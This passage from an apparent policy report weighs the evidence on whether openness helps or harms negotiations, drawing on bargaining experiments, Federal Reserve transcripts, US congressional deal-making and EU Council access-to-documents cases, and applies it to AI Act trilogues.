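Toughness can leave both sides worse off. In an invented example, Parliament's negotiator values winning on outside testing at 8 points and winning on incident reporting at 2, while the Council's negotiator values them the other way round. If they split each issue down the middle, each gets 5 points. If each gives way on the issue they care less about, each gets 8. To find that swap, both have to reveal what they would give up, which is awkward when a constituent is listening for signs of weakness.

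The finding supports the account of posturing in Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?*. It fits less well with Perry and Samuelson's model, in which a watched negotiator is tough because the other side has become more willing to concede. If that had been the main effect, one side's gain should have offset much of the other's loss.

The effect is not universal. In follow-up work in 1986, Pruitt, Carnevale and colleagues found that surveillance made men more contentious but not women, which suggests that negotiators behave as they think their constituents expect. Time pressure, the size of the conflict and the other side's tactics also change how people negotiate. A rapporteur in the twentieth hour of a trilogue faces several of these influences at once, and an experiment that varies only the audience can't show which is strongest.

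### Committees that want to look clever

Openness can also lead to worse decisions when everyone in the room wants the same thing. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, had two-person committees in a laboratory choose whether to keep or change the status quo. Change required both votes. Each member received a private hint about which choice was right. The hint was always right for able members and right more often than not for the others. The two took a straw poll, talked and then voted. A third participant, standing in for the public or an employer, estimated how able each member was, and the members' earnings depended on that estimate.

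Fehrler and Hughes compared three arrangements. Under secrecy, the third participant saw only the decision. Under "mild transparency", that person also saw how each member voted. Under full transparency, they saw the decision, the votes and the messages.

In theory, full transparency does harm because switching sides after hearing a colleague's evidence reveals that a member is less able, since able members never need to switch. Less able members therefore stick to their first position even when it now looks wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all members are able and the others' hints are right 60% of the time. Under secrecy, members admit how good their hints are, so the committee errs only when both members are less able (a quarter of cases) and their pooled guess is wrong (40% of those), which gives an error rate of 10%.

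Under full transparency, each member votes according to their own hint, which is right 80% of the time on average. Change requires both votes, so when change is the right choice, the committee adopts it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and wrongly keeps the status quo in the other 36%. When the status quo is right, the committee abandons it only if both members are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. If the two situations are equally common, the overall error rate is 20%, twice the rate under secrecy.

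The laboratory results mostly followed the theory. Committees made more wrong decisions under full transparency than under secrecy, although members were more honest in public than the model predicts. The model also predicts that mild transparency, in which votes are published but the discussion stays private, should do no harm, because members can still pool what they know and vote together. In the laboratory, however, the error rate under mild transparency was very similar to the rate under full transparency. Publishing votes but not discussions may therefore not be a safe compromise.

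In this design, openness makes a committee more likely to keep the status quo, which for frontier AI often means having no duty. With the invented numbers, openness cuts unneeded changes from 10% to 4% but raises missed changes from 10% to 36%. Openness is better only if an unnecessary rule is more than about four times as bad as a missing one (26 points of extra error against 6 saved). Some opponents of the AI Act may well think it is, but most people who want safety rules do not.

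However, Fehrler and Hughes leave out the main reason for wanting openness. Their committee members care about their reputations, but nobody tries to buy their votes. The experiment can therefore measure the harm transparency does, but not the vote-buying it might prevent.

### Publicity in Vietnam's National Assembly

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports an experiment on delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, who can question ministers in "query sessions" even though Vietnam is a single-party state. With VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, the researchers built individual web pages for 144 of the 463 delegates, chosen at random. The pages carried debates, transcripts of the delegate's questions and a scorecard, and the team updated them during one session of the Assembly.

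On average, the publicity made no difference to how delegates performed. The results were different in provinces where more people had internet subscriptions and so could have read the pages. Where about 8% of people subscribed, as in Vietnam's two largest cities, publicised delegates asked significantly fewer questions and criticised ministers directly over 12% less than delegates without pages. Publicised delegates were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. The authorities were less likely to renominate them, or placed them in districts that were harder to win, and voters don't seem to have been responsible for the difference.

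Delegates were chosen at random to get web pages, but the evidence for the drop in questions is weaker than this suggests, because it depends on comparing provinces with different levels of internet use. Those levels weren't randomly assigned, and big cities differ from the countryside in many ways that might affect how delegates respond to attention. Malesky and colleagues themselves call these later findings "more speculative", and Anderson's World Bank working paper, *Sunshine works*, disputes their reading of the experiment. The evidence on re-election is stronger because it doesn't depend on the comparison between provinces.

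An authoritarian assembly is a poor guide to a democratic one because different people can punish a delegate. Malesky and colleagues argue that authoritarian assemblies let a regime hear complaints in a controlled setting, and that public disagreement threatens this. A delegate who embarrasses a minister has to worry about the party leadership, while a critic in a democracy may gain votes. Openness seems to have had the opposite effect in Uganda, which is only partly free but has competitive elections. According to Malesky and colleagues, a pilot study there by Humphreys and Weinstein found that members of parliament who received public scorecards were 50% more likely to take part in later sessions.

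EU negotiators fall between the two. Members of the European Parliament face voters, but in many countries a national party decides who stands and how high on the list. The Council's ambassadors answer to their governments and never face voters. Publishing the ambassadors' positions would expose them to their superiors and other governments as well as the public, and they might say less as a result. The penalty would be a reprimand or a worse posting, a much milder threat than in Vietnam.

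A later experiment in the same assembly varied what delegates knew without changing who was watching them. Malesky, Todd and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes*, briefed some delegates on the opinions of citizens in their province and others on the preferences of local firms, and gave a third group no briefing. Delegates briefed on citizens' opinions prepared more for the debate and were more likely to speak than the third group, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of randomised trials, though the evidence on what they said was mixed. Even cautious delegates may therefore respond to the public when they learn what it wants. The equivalent for AI rules would be to give negotiators good evidence of public opinion during closed talks, without opening up the bargaining itself.

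### Comparing the laboratory with a trilogue

In all these experiments, people behave differently when others can see them, but the effect depends on who is watching. Bargainers reach fairer divisions when they can all see the whole discussion. When a constituent, employer or ruling party can see it, people defend positions they doubt or go quiet. Keeping discussions private from outsiders can therefore help a group agree or decide well, but private talks among only some members let them exclude the rest. Trilogues involve both kinds of privacy, because the public and most members of the Parliament see little of them.

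Laboratory tasks are simple on purpose. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* explains that researchers avoid realistic labels so that others can repeat the work and the results reflect the rules of the game rather than feelings about a topic. As a result, the tasks lack several features of a negotiation over AI rules.

None of the bargaining games includes a paid lobbyist. The closest experiment, by Kartal and Tremewan, studied advisers with conflicts of interest. Decision makers were more accurate when advisers had to disclose their conflicts. The evidence for voluntary disclosure was much weaker, and the benefits of disclosure declined over time. These results support contact transparency, particularly mandatory registers, but the decline is a reason for caution because a register of lobbying meetings has to work for years. The advisers also lacked a lobbyist's main assets, such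 as long acquaintance with the negotiators and the means to reward them later.

The experiments also leave out technical complexity. A student who gets zero tokens knows it immediately, but a negotiator who accepts a company's definition of "serious incident" may not find out for years what it excluded. Because complexity makes it harder to notice being cut out of a private deal, private channels are probably more harmful in real negotiations than in the laboratory. But complexity also strengthens the case for some privacy. Negotiators working on technical rules often need to admit that they don't understand something, and Fehrler and Hughes found that people are less willing to abandon a first position when others are judging their ability.

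Most of the experimenters also reshuffled the groups after every round to stop players building relationships. Real negotiators meet again and again, and companies deal with the same officials for years. Kogelmann's argument that openness helps lobbyists depends on such repeated dealing, so these experiments can't test it. *Durable Coalitions and Communication* (Baron, Bowen and Nunnari, 2016) is a little closer to real negotiation, because its committees bargained repeatedly and each deal stayed in force until the members replaced it. Public talk produced more deals that gave everyone a reasonable share, while private talk produced more that favoured a majority. The skew towards majorities in private talks thus persists under some repetition, at least over an hour or two.

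The last gap between these experiments and AI negotiations is that the people whom an AI system might harm are mostly neither at the table nor watching. Agranov and Tergiman's students divide their own money, so a more equal split is a reasonable measure of a better result. The third participant in Fehrler and Hughes's committee loses when the committee is wrong, but that person is also watching and judging. A company, a government and a parliamentary group could divide the gains from a weak safety rule equally and leave the risk with everyone else.

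## Before-and-after studies of legislatures and committees

Studies of real committees can fill some of the gaps that laboratory games leave. If a body becomes more open and has records from before and after the change, researchers can compare the two periods. But the members, the leader and the subject matter usually change too, so a fall in disagreement may have little to do with openness. The better studies use people whom the change should have affected less as a comparison group.

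### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. Twelve members vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that nobody kept the recordings. In October 1993, after pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed agreed to publish them, and soon extended the policy to future meetings, with a five-year delay.

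Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication. Greenspan had opposed the change, telling Congress that members would stop offering "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested his prediction on data from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan opened each policy discussion by proposing an interest rate, and the researchers coded whether each member then agreed with him. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud. The result held when Meade and Stasavage controlled for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

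*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives counts from the same data, excluding 1993. The figures below for regional presidents are the totals minus the governors' counts.

| Voting members, 32 meetings in each period | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions given | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| – governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
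| – regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Voted against him | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| – governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| – regional presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Spoken disagreement at the Fed fell from about 15% of opinions to 8%. Dissenting votes fell even further, although the release of transcripts should not have affected them directly because the Fed published votes in both periods. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes after controlling for other influences, but the raw counts still suggest that members had other reasons to agree with Greenspan more often. The Clinton administration appointed several new governors in these years, many of them academic economists, and the governors were the group that changed most.

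Swank and colleagues offer another explanation, that committee members settle their differences privately before the meeting. In their model, members want to look competent, and competent people who study the same evidence should mostly agree. If outsiders will read the transcript, members therefore have a reason to arrive in agreement, and disagreement falls in both speeches and votes.

The former governor Laurence Meyer described such meetings in a memoir. Greenspan at first visited the governors one by one before each FOMC meeting. Later he shared his thinking at a board meeting the day before, where Meyer found the discussion much freer than in the formal session. The regional presidents did not take part, which fits the smaller drop in their dissent. But Meyer joined the board only in 1996, so his account can't show that private talks were rarer before 1993.

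Swank and colleagues also checked whether the Fed had easier decisions to make in the later period. Its decisions were probably harder then, since by their count it changed rates ten times in 1994–1997, compared with five in 1989–1992, and departed more often from the direction it had signalled at the previous meeting.

In the model, publishing the formal meeting changes nothing if everyone attends the private one. If some members are left out, the rest may settle the matter with less information, and the public is typically worse off than with an ordinary closed meeting. Broadcasting trilogues live carries this risk, because negotiators could move their discussions to the technical meetings and bilateral contacts they already have.

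Closed meetings can also distort decisions in this model. Suppose three members each have an even chance of being able. Able members always read the economy correctly, and the others guess. The committee starts out sceptical of changing the rate and should do so only if all three members favour it. Outsiders who see a change infer that all three agreed, and raise their estimate of the chance that any one member is able from 50% to 64%. If they see no change, they lower it to 46%. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change the rate when only two of them favour it, and then claim to have been unanimous.

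Similar concealment has occurred outside the Fed. Meade (2005) notes that in the late 1800s, the dissent rate on the US Supreme Court was 40% in the justices' private conference votes and 9% in their official decisions.

### More preparation, less argument

Disagreement is only one measure of a good discussion. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, the economists Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for two effects. Members who expect others to read their words may prepare better (the discipline effect), but may also be less willing to disagree with the group (the conformity effect).

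Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, following the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first present their views of the economy, which they can prepare in advance, and then respond to the chairman's proposal, which requires more improvisation. To measure what members talked about, they used a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together into topics.

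After 1993, the average member used 53% more numbers in the economic discussion. In the policy discussion, members used 30% more words and 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have replaced conversation with prepared speeches.

Part of this change may come from how the transcripts were edited rather than from the meetings themselves. According to the Federal Reserve, from 1994 its staff lightly edited the speakers' words, and participants could review the transcript for accuracy. An editor who removed short interruptions would make a lively meeting look more formal.

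To separate the effect of publication from other influences, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them more, while editing, a recession or a new fashion in economics should affect everyone about equally. The study reports its results as the difference between two members whose Fed experience differs by 20 years.

| After 1993, the less experienced member, relative to the veteran | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
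|---|---|---|
| Use of numbers | Up by about half | Up 78% |
| Separate statements | No clear difference | Down 34% |
| Questions | No clear difference | Down 52% |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |

Newcomers brought more evidence to the prepared discussion and took less part in the improvised one, where their topics also became more typical of people who agreed with Greenspan. When the researchers repeated the test as if the reform had happened in October 1990, they found almost no effect, which makes it less likely that newcomers were already diverging from veterans before the real reform.

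To judge whether discipline or conformity had the stronger effect, Hansen and colleagues measured how far members took up topics that a colleague had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. But colleagues may adopt a topic without making a better decision, and the comparison misses any change that affected newcomers and veterans equally, such as everyone becoming a little more timid because of publication. Hansen and colleagues also applied their method to Meade's record of who disagreed with Greenspan, and found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

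Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, studied a longer period and reached a more favourable conclusion. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases used to give reasons. Such language appeared in 14.3% of sentences before 1993 and 18.6% afterwards. The increase began almost exactly when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years too early for publication to have caused it. After controlling for the chairman, the economy and other factors, they found that publication had no significant effect in either direction. Members used fewer informal expressions at first, but this largely wore off.

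Their measure has its own weakness, since a prepared speech can contain many reasons without responding to anyone. Still, the Greenspan finding is a serious objection to simple before-and-after comparisons. Gardner and Woolley also argue that the drop in dissent that Meade and Stasavage found was small, started from a low level, and could reflect more moderate members or a chairman who worked harder for agreement.

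*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It uses an index that estimates disagreement from members' language. The index's average, computed from the transcripts, was 0.43 before the autumn of 1993 and 0.24 from 1994 to early 2019. However, the decline began in the early 1980s and continued into the early 2000s, so comparing the two averages means attributing to publication part of a decline that began years earlier.

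### Did the decisions get worse?

Meade and Stasavage suggest that quieter members may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate policy. But his views may have dominated anyway, since the committee's decisions have historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025).

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, try to measure the quality of members' advice directly. Using data from 1970 to 2008, they model each member as recommending tighter or looser policy on the basis of private information, a personal leaning and a concern for reputation. They estimate how often each member recommended the policy that suited the economy, and how often the same member would have done so under the other rules.

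Publication reduced dissent on average, but members gave the right advice more often. The main reason is that members with a strong leaning hid it to look competent and unbiased, which improved their recommendations. Secrecy did better in booms and publicity in recessions, but publicity did better overall if the public minds both kinds of error equally.

These estimates depend on the model's assumption that each situation has a correct policy and that some members always know it. Negotiators over AI rules often disagree about aims as well as facts, so a correct policy would be much harder to define. The study does expose a gap in the earlier argument, because less dissent can mean that members are suppressing either good objections or prejudices, and a count of objections can't distinguish between them.

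Ortiz and Rodrigo find something similar. The disagreement that members still expressed after 1993 was at least as informative about future economic growth as before, and perhaps more so, although their statistical tests are too imprecise to confirm a change. Their main result concerns the minutes, which the Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting and which describe the range of views without quoting individuals. Adding the disagreement they detected in the minutes to a model built on 123 public economic series reduced its forecasting errors by about 4% for the period from late 2008 to early 2026, while adding the committee's official statements about risk did not improve the forecasts.

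Publishing only jointly agreed reasons tends to hide disagreement, because the explanation is itself a compromise and the people drafting it tend to leave out what divided them. Publishing the process through unattributed minutes can show outsiders that participants were split, and over what, without exposing any one person. Nobody has tested whether such minutes would work as well in a trilogue, where each side has only a few people and readers could easily guess who said what.

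The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice resemble FOMC members more than ministers do, because they have professional reputations and no voters. Their duty of confidentiality lasts until July 2030, five years after the Code came out, which happens to match the Fed's delay in releasing transcripts. A promise to release transcripts at that point might have made the chairs prepare more and argue less freely. It would have done little to help outsiders influence the rules, because the EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force.

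### Congress: private deals and leaked ones

Members of the FOMC mostly want the same thing and disagree about how to get it, whereas legislators also disagree about what they want and so have concessions to hide. The standard example of openness doing harm is the opening of US congressional committees in the 1970s, which D'Angelo and Ranalli link to the growth of business lobbying. Defenders of openness prefer to cite the House of Representatives' installation of television cameras in 1979, after which Congress's approval ratings improved for ten years. Both comparisons follow a single legislature, with no control group, through a decade in which much else changed. A study could settle the matter by comparing committees that opened at different dates and checking whether lobbying, deadlock or the content of bills changed first in those that opened first.

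The modern argument is mostly about individual negotiations. Oldham's *Is Too Much Transparency Crippling Congressional Deal-Making?* summarises the argument by political scientists Sarah Binder and Frances Lee that the best deals trade one party's priorities for the other's. For example, a bill might give Republicans tax credits for businesses and Democrats money for public railways. Each half is unpopular with one party's supporters, who may accept the whole package but would revolt if they heard about the concession first. Private talks let negotiators present the gains and losses together.

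Binder and Lee's main example is the attempt by President Obama and the Republican House Speaker, John Boehner, to negotiate a "grand bargain" in 2011 that would raise tax revenue, slow the growth of benefit programmes and reduce the deficit. Word got out that Boehner was considering tax increases, and conservative House Republicans were furious. Both sides also leaked details to make the other look bad, and the talks collapsed.

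The leaks clearly hurt, but they may not have been decisive. Boehner's members objected to the higher taxes as well as to learning about them from the press, and he would eventually have needed their votes. Secrecy could have saved the deal only if enough of them would have accepted, in a finished package, tax increases that they rejected as a rumour. Nobody can check this, because the package was never finished.

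Gary Bass, Danielle Brian and Norman Eisen, who defend open government, reply with a second case from the same year. Congress set up a "super committee" of members from both parties to negotiate a deficit deal. It met in secret and still failed, because the parties disagreed about policy. The comparison is useful because the subject and the parties were almost the same, but it is imperfect because the first failure had already soured relations. Bass and colleagues add that reformers assume a bipartisan deal is necessarily a good one.

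Binder answered that she had never claimed privacy was enough to end deadlock. She pointed to immigration reform in 2013, when four Democratic and four Republican senators negotiated a bill. The Republicans were considering a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the Democrats could have embarrassed them by telling reporters. The Democrats kept quiet, and the bill passed the Senate. Members of the House from both parties also held meetings about it, but the bill got no further because most House Republicans preferred the existing law.

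These cases suggest that privacy helps when both sides would prefer some available deal to none, but can't create such a deal where none exists. The AI Act fits the first description, since the December 2023 talks produced an agreement despite leaks. But the sample is tiny, and people on each side of the dispute chose the cases that suited them. It also leaves out secret talks that failed unnoticed.

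*Closed-Door Compromise*, an essay by three political scientists for the Social Science Research Council, describes a survey experiment on what legislators expect from public and private negotiations, conducted at a 2017 conference of US state legislators. The researchers asked 208 legislators and 141 staff to imagine being invited by the other party to negotiate over spending. Some read that a newspaper reporter would attend and publish the proposals and counterproposals, while others read that the meeting would be private and the newspaper would report only the result.

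Legislators thought a compromise was less likely in the public meeting, but that politicians were more likely to attend it. Refusing a public invitation looks bad, and accepting a private one can look secretive. Higher attendance can therefore offset the lower chance of compromise. In a hypothetical case where 80% would attend a public meeting and 40% of those meetings would succeed, 32% of invitations would lead to a deal. If 60% would attend a private meeting and 50% of those would succeed, the figure would be 30%.

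EU institutions can hardly refuse to attend a trilogue, so the second effect should matter less in Brussels and the case for privacy should be stronger there. But the experiment measured expectations about an imaginary meeting, and politicians may overestimate how harshly voters punish compromise.

The same essay reports that nearly a quarter of state legislators vote against compromises that would move policy towards what they want. Those who fear punishment from voters, especially in party primaries, are more likely to do so. This is the strongest sign in the American evidence that posturing does harm, but it concerns votes on finished proposals, so closing the talks would not protect legislators who still have to vote in public.

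Secrecy in Congress also leaves members knowing less than their own leaders. In *Legislating in the Dark*, which Oldham discusses, James Curry found that House leaders keep control by drafting bills privately, changing them shortly before votes and using complicated wording. Ordinary members often don't fully understand the bills they pass. Most members of the European Parliament are in a similar position when a trilogue deal reaches them for a single vote.

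Curry thinks involving every member in every bill would be a disaster. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge proposes transparency of reasons as a compromise. It is unclear whether leaders who benefit from their colleagues' ignorance would write honest reasons.

### The Council of the EU

The evidence closest to the AI Act talks concerns the Council, which is a party to them. Since December 2009, the Lisbon Treaty has required ministers to deliberate and vote on draft laws in public, but the working parties and Coreper, which do most of the negotiating, still meet in private. Swank and colleagues cite Stasavage's research on earlier attempts to open the Council, which found that ministers tended to present a united front despite their divisions and used subsidiary committees to hide disagreements. Fed governors responded in much the same way, by meeting privately.

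Later researchers measured openness by the records that the Council releases. In *Striking a Pose* (2013), James Cross studied governments' positions across a range of policy areas and found that greater openness went with more polarised positions, which increases the risk of deadlock. Sara Hagemann and Fabio Franchino argue in *Transparency vs Efficiency?* (2016) that publishing records makes governments' positions more credible, which prolongs negotiations but makes them less likely to fail.

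These findings are compatible. If the Council is right that governments find it hard to abandon public positions, they may hold to harder demands for longer. But other governments then know which objections are serious and can design a text that survives them. Cross measured hard demands, which do not necessarily cause a law to fail.

The main doubt about any such comparison is that openness was not assigned at random. If the Council withholds documents on its most divisive laws, the open files will be the easy ones, and openness will look less harmful than it is. It will look more harmful than it is if journalists and campaigners force the release of papers on those laws. Enlargement also complicates the comparison, because ten countries joined the EU in 2004, while the institutions were becoming more open.

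### Does publicity improve lobbyists' arguments?

Openness might also change how companies behave. Advocates of publicity have traditionally argued that people are ashamed to make purely selfish demands in front of others, so a lobbyist who has to speak publicly will appeal to the common good and may come to ask for less. The political scientist Daniel Naurin tested the first part of this claim in *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007) by comparing how business lobbyists argued in public and in private.

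He found little sign that publicity civilised lobbyists, who already appealed to the public interest behind closed doors and did not do so more in public. This makes sense because an official has to justify a decision to other people, so a private letter that says only "this would cost us money" is of little use. In public, a trade association is also speaking to its own members, who pay it to defend their interests.

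The main weakness of the comparison is that lobbyists choose what to say publicly, so their public and private statements may concern different subjects or different stages of a law. A company can also easily appeal to the public interest in public or in private, for example by describing a narrow definition of "incident" as good for innovation. Publishing lobbying letters would therefore probably do little to improve the arguments in them, but it would show outsiders what each company had asked for.

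| What became public | What improved | What worsened | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed transcripts, after five years (from 1993) | Members used more data; by one estimate they gave better advice | Fewer questions and less spoken disagreement; some debate may have moved to private meetings | New governors, Greenspan's leadership and an older decline in disagreement |
| US congressional committee sessions and votes on amendments (1970s) | Citizens and friendly groups could check on members | Business lobbyists could check on them too, and lobbying grew | Business reaction to new regulation; new rules on political donations |
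| Televised sessions of the US House (1979) | Approval of Congress rose for ten years | No measured harm | Changes in the economy and in politics |
| Details of the Obama–Boehner talks, through leaks (2011) | House members learned of a concession they opposed | The talks collapsed | Those members might have rejected the finished deal |
| EU Council records | Positions became more credible and talks failed less often | Positions became more polarised and talks took longer | The Council releases more on some laws than on others |
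| Business lobbyists' arguments to officials | Outsiders could see the requests | No measured harm, but no more appeal to the common good either | Lobbyists choose what to say in public |

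## EU records of trilogue documents, court cases and lobbying

Researchers need to know who could see a negotiation to judge how openness affected it. That is hard to establish for EU trilogues, because the people entitled to access under the rules differ from those who get it through the institutions' habits or private contacts. Ombudsman inquiries, court judgments, access statistics and lobbying registers each cover part of this. Officials and campaigners compiled these records for their own purposes, and most of them are better evidence of who got access than of what the access changed.

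### The Ombudsman's inquiries

Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, finished an inquiry into trilogues in July 2016 and made non-binding proposals to the EU institutions. By ClientEarth's count, the institutions had carried out only two of them by May 2025, publishing their opening positions and the final outcomes. They still didn't routinely publish trilogue calendars, summary agendas or the documents that negotiators tabled. In 2016 the institutions had also promised to work towards a joint database of legislative files.

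People without contacts notice these gaps most. In April 2022, a legal scholar tried to find out which of the EU's main climate proposals had reached trilogues. The Parliament's enquiry service replied that no website listed ongoing trilogues, and suggested search filters that produced 151 files to check one by one. The scholar eventually got the answer from a member of the Parliament who saw the question on social media, and from a rapporteur who was by chance in the same security queue at Helsinki Airport.

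In October 2023, the Ombudsman opened another inquiry, into how the institutions handle requests for legislative documents. According to the Council of the EU's *Council annual report on access to documents* (2026), she asked the Council for statistics on three legislative files, then inspected its decisions to refuse access or release only part of a document, along with 15 decisions to release everything. In December 2024, she concluded that the Council was falling short of the openness that EU law requires for legislation. Because she looked mainly at refusals, the inquiry provides good evidence of how the Council justifies secrecy but little evidence of how often it refuses access.

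In the European Ombudsman's *Follow-up to the suggestions in the above-mentioned inquiry* (2025), her successor, Teresa Anjinho, repeated the main criticism that the Council had not given sufficiently concrete arguments and evidence for withholding legislative documents. She also welcomed some improvements, including the Council's work on the EU Law Tracker, a joint website for following legislation.

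In a case about ongoing trilogues, the Ombudsman agreed that the Council could black out its red lines, fallback positions and points of flexibility, but wanted provisional compromises and the institutions' evolving proposals to be available on request. This distinction makes sense. The other side has already seen the proposals, so publishing them gives away nothing in the bargaining, whereas publishing a fallback position would let the other side know how far to push.

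### When an institution may withhold a text

A 2001 regulation gives the public a right of access to EU institutions' documents. While a decision is pending, an institution can refuse access if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Most of the law on how this applies to trilogues comes from cases brought by Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official.

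In April 2015, De Capitani asked the Parliament for the four-column documents of ongoing trilogues. After he narrowed the request to justice, home affairs and data protection, the Parliament identified seven documents. It released five in full but withheld the fourth column of the two about Europol, the EU's police agency. It argued that disclosure would expose the rapporteur to public pressure and make the Council's Presidency warier of sharing information. It also said its own team would have to decide too early where to give way, which would "complicate dramatically" the search for an agreement.

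Under the EU General Court's ruling in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), an institution that withholds a document to protect its decision-making must explain how releasing it would specifically and actually harm that decision-making, and the harm must be substantial. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. The institution doesn't have to prove the risk with evidence, but its decision must contain "tangible elements" from which a reader could infer the risk.

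The Court rejected a request from the Council and the Commission to presume that the fourth column should stay closed during talks. The presumption would have spared the institutions from justifying each refusal. The EU General Court's *The European Parliament must in principle grant access, on specific request* (2018) summarises the result in its title. By then De Capitani no longer needed the two tables, because the Parliament had put them online after the Europol law was finished.

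His next case concerned papers from the Council's working parties on a law about companies' financial statements, including governments' comments and proposed amendments. The EU General Court's *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023) reports that none of the Council's grounds for refusal showed a concrete, actual and non-hypothetical threat to the law-making process. The Council had cited outside pressure as one ground, but the judges required it to establish such pressure with certainty and found no tangible evidence in the file, according to JURIST's *European General Court rules EU Council documents must be publicly accessible* (2023).

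De Capitani did not win everything he wanted. The Court rejected his argument that the Lisbon Treaty, which requires the Council to meet in public when it debates and votes on laws, left no room for withholding legislative documents. He told Agence Europe, in *EU Council must grant access on request to documents*, that he had "mixed feelings" because people would still have to ask for each document.

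The most recent judgment, the EU General Court's *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025), concerned two compilations of governments' comments on proposed asylum laws. De Capitani had requested 33 working papers in March 2023, during the negotiations. The Council released 27 in full and three in part. It refused to release the two compilations, arguing that they would reveal the trade-offs that governments had requested or accepted and so weaken its negotiating position against the Parliament. The judges agreed with Finland that the same explanation would apply to any compilation of governments' positions on a law that the Council regarded as sensitive. They annulled the refusal on 29 October 2025, more than a year after the laws had passed and the Council had made the papers public.

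| Reason for withholding a text | Who gave it | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders would put pressure on the negotiators | Parliament and Council | The institution must establish the pressure with certainty |
| The text is provisional, so people would misread it | Parliament | People understand that a compromise can change until everything is agreed |
| Governments could not move from positions that the public had seen | Council | People understand that the author of a proposal may amend it |
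| The subject is sensitive | Parliament, on police cooperation; Council, on asylum | The subject isn't enough; the content of the document must be sensitive |
| Governments' comments would reveal trade-offs and weaken the Council | Council | The reason would fit any such compilation |

De Capitani also wanted the Council to put the papers it had released to him in its public register. The Court ruled this claim inadmissible because the right of access doesn't include a right to publication. One applicant can therefore obtain a paper that everyone else must request separately. De Capitani has appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. El Harch, in *CJEU, 29 October 2025, De Capitani v. Council of the European Union*, concludes that the judgment made refusals harder to justify but also showed the limits of what courts can do against entrenched institutional resistance.

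### What the judgments prove about bargaining

The Parliament and the Council had strong incentives to describe the harm that disclosure does. Their lawyers knew what was in the papers and who had written them, and the test let them rely on plausible facts instead of proof. Yet the reasons they gave would apply to almost any negotiation. If officials had often seen a released document cause a deal to fail, at least one refusal would probably have mentioned an example. The judgments are therefore some evidence that the institutions' fears are based more on assumption than on experience.

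The rulings are much weaker evidence that disclosure is harmless. The judges reviewed the letters refusing access and did not compare open negotiations with closed ones. In the asylum case, France gave the Court more detailed arguments. It said, for example, that one paper described limitations of Eurodac, the EU's database for identifying asylum seekers and irregular migrants, and that hostile actors could exploit the governments' divisions. Some of these arguments may have been right, but the Court set them aside because the Council had not included them in its original decision.

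The legal test also excludes the strongest academic argument for secrecy. Stasavage's model and the experiments on watched negotiators predict that people hold out more often, on average, when they have an audience. An official who cited them to justify withholding a document would be making the kind of general argument that the Court rejects. Moderate harm doesn't count either. If publishing every four-column document made trilogues a month longer, a government might reasonably decide that publication wasn't worth the delay, but a judge might not find that it seriously undermined the process.

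The papers the institutions did release may be better evidence. The Council gave De Capitani 27 working papers in full while talks were under way, and the asylum laws still passed in May 2024. However, officials presumably released the papers they thought least risky, so the comparison is biased towards finding no harm. A better study would take similar laws whose four-column documents became public at different stages, and compare how long the talks lasted and how far each side moved.

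Even that study could miss a change in how negotiators use the documents. After the 2018 judgment, a lawyer in the Commission's legal service predicted that negotiators would wait longer before writing compromises into the fourth column, or mark them more clearly as provisional. If they also moved the real bargaining into unrecorded conversations, much as Fed governors seem to have settled differences before their formal meetings, the released documents would look harmless because they contained less.

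### The Council's figures for 2025

The Council of the EU reports that it granted 74 negotiating mandates in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, and that all of them were public. Under the Council's policy, this refers to its opening mandates, not the revised ones.

The Council also reports that 87.9% of the legislative documents it added to its register in 2025 were fully available to the public. Most of them began as LIMITE documents, which are listed in the register but not open to the public.

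| Legislative documents added to the register in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public as soon as the Council issued them | 1,953 | 9% |
| LIMITE at first, fully public later | 16,798 | 79% |
| LIMITE at first, not fully public | 2,585 | 12% |
| Total | 21,336 | 100% |

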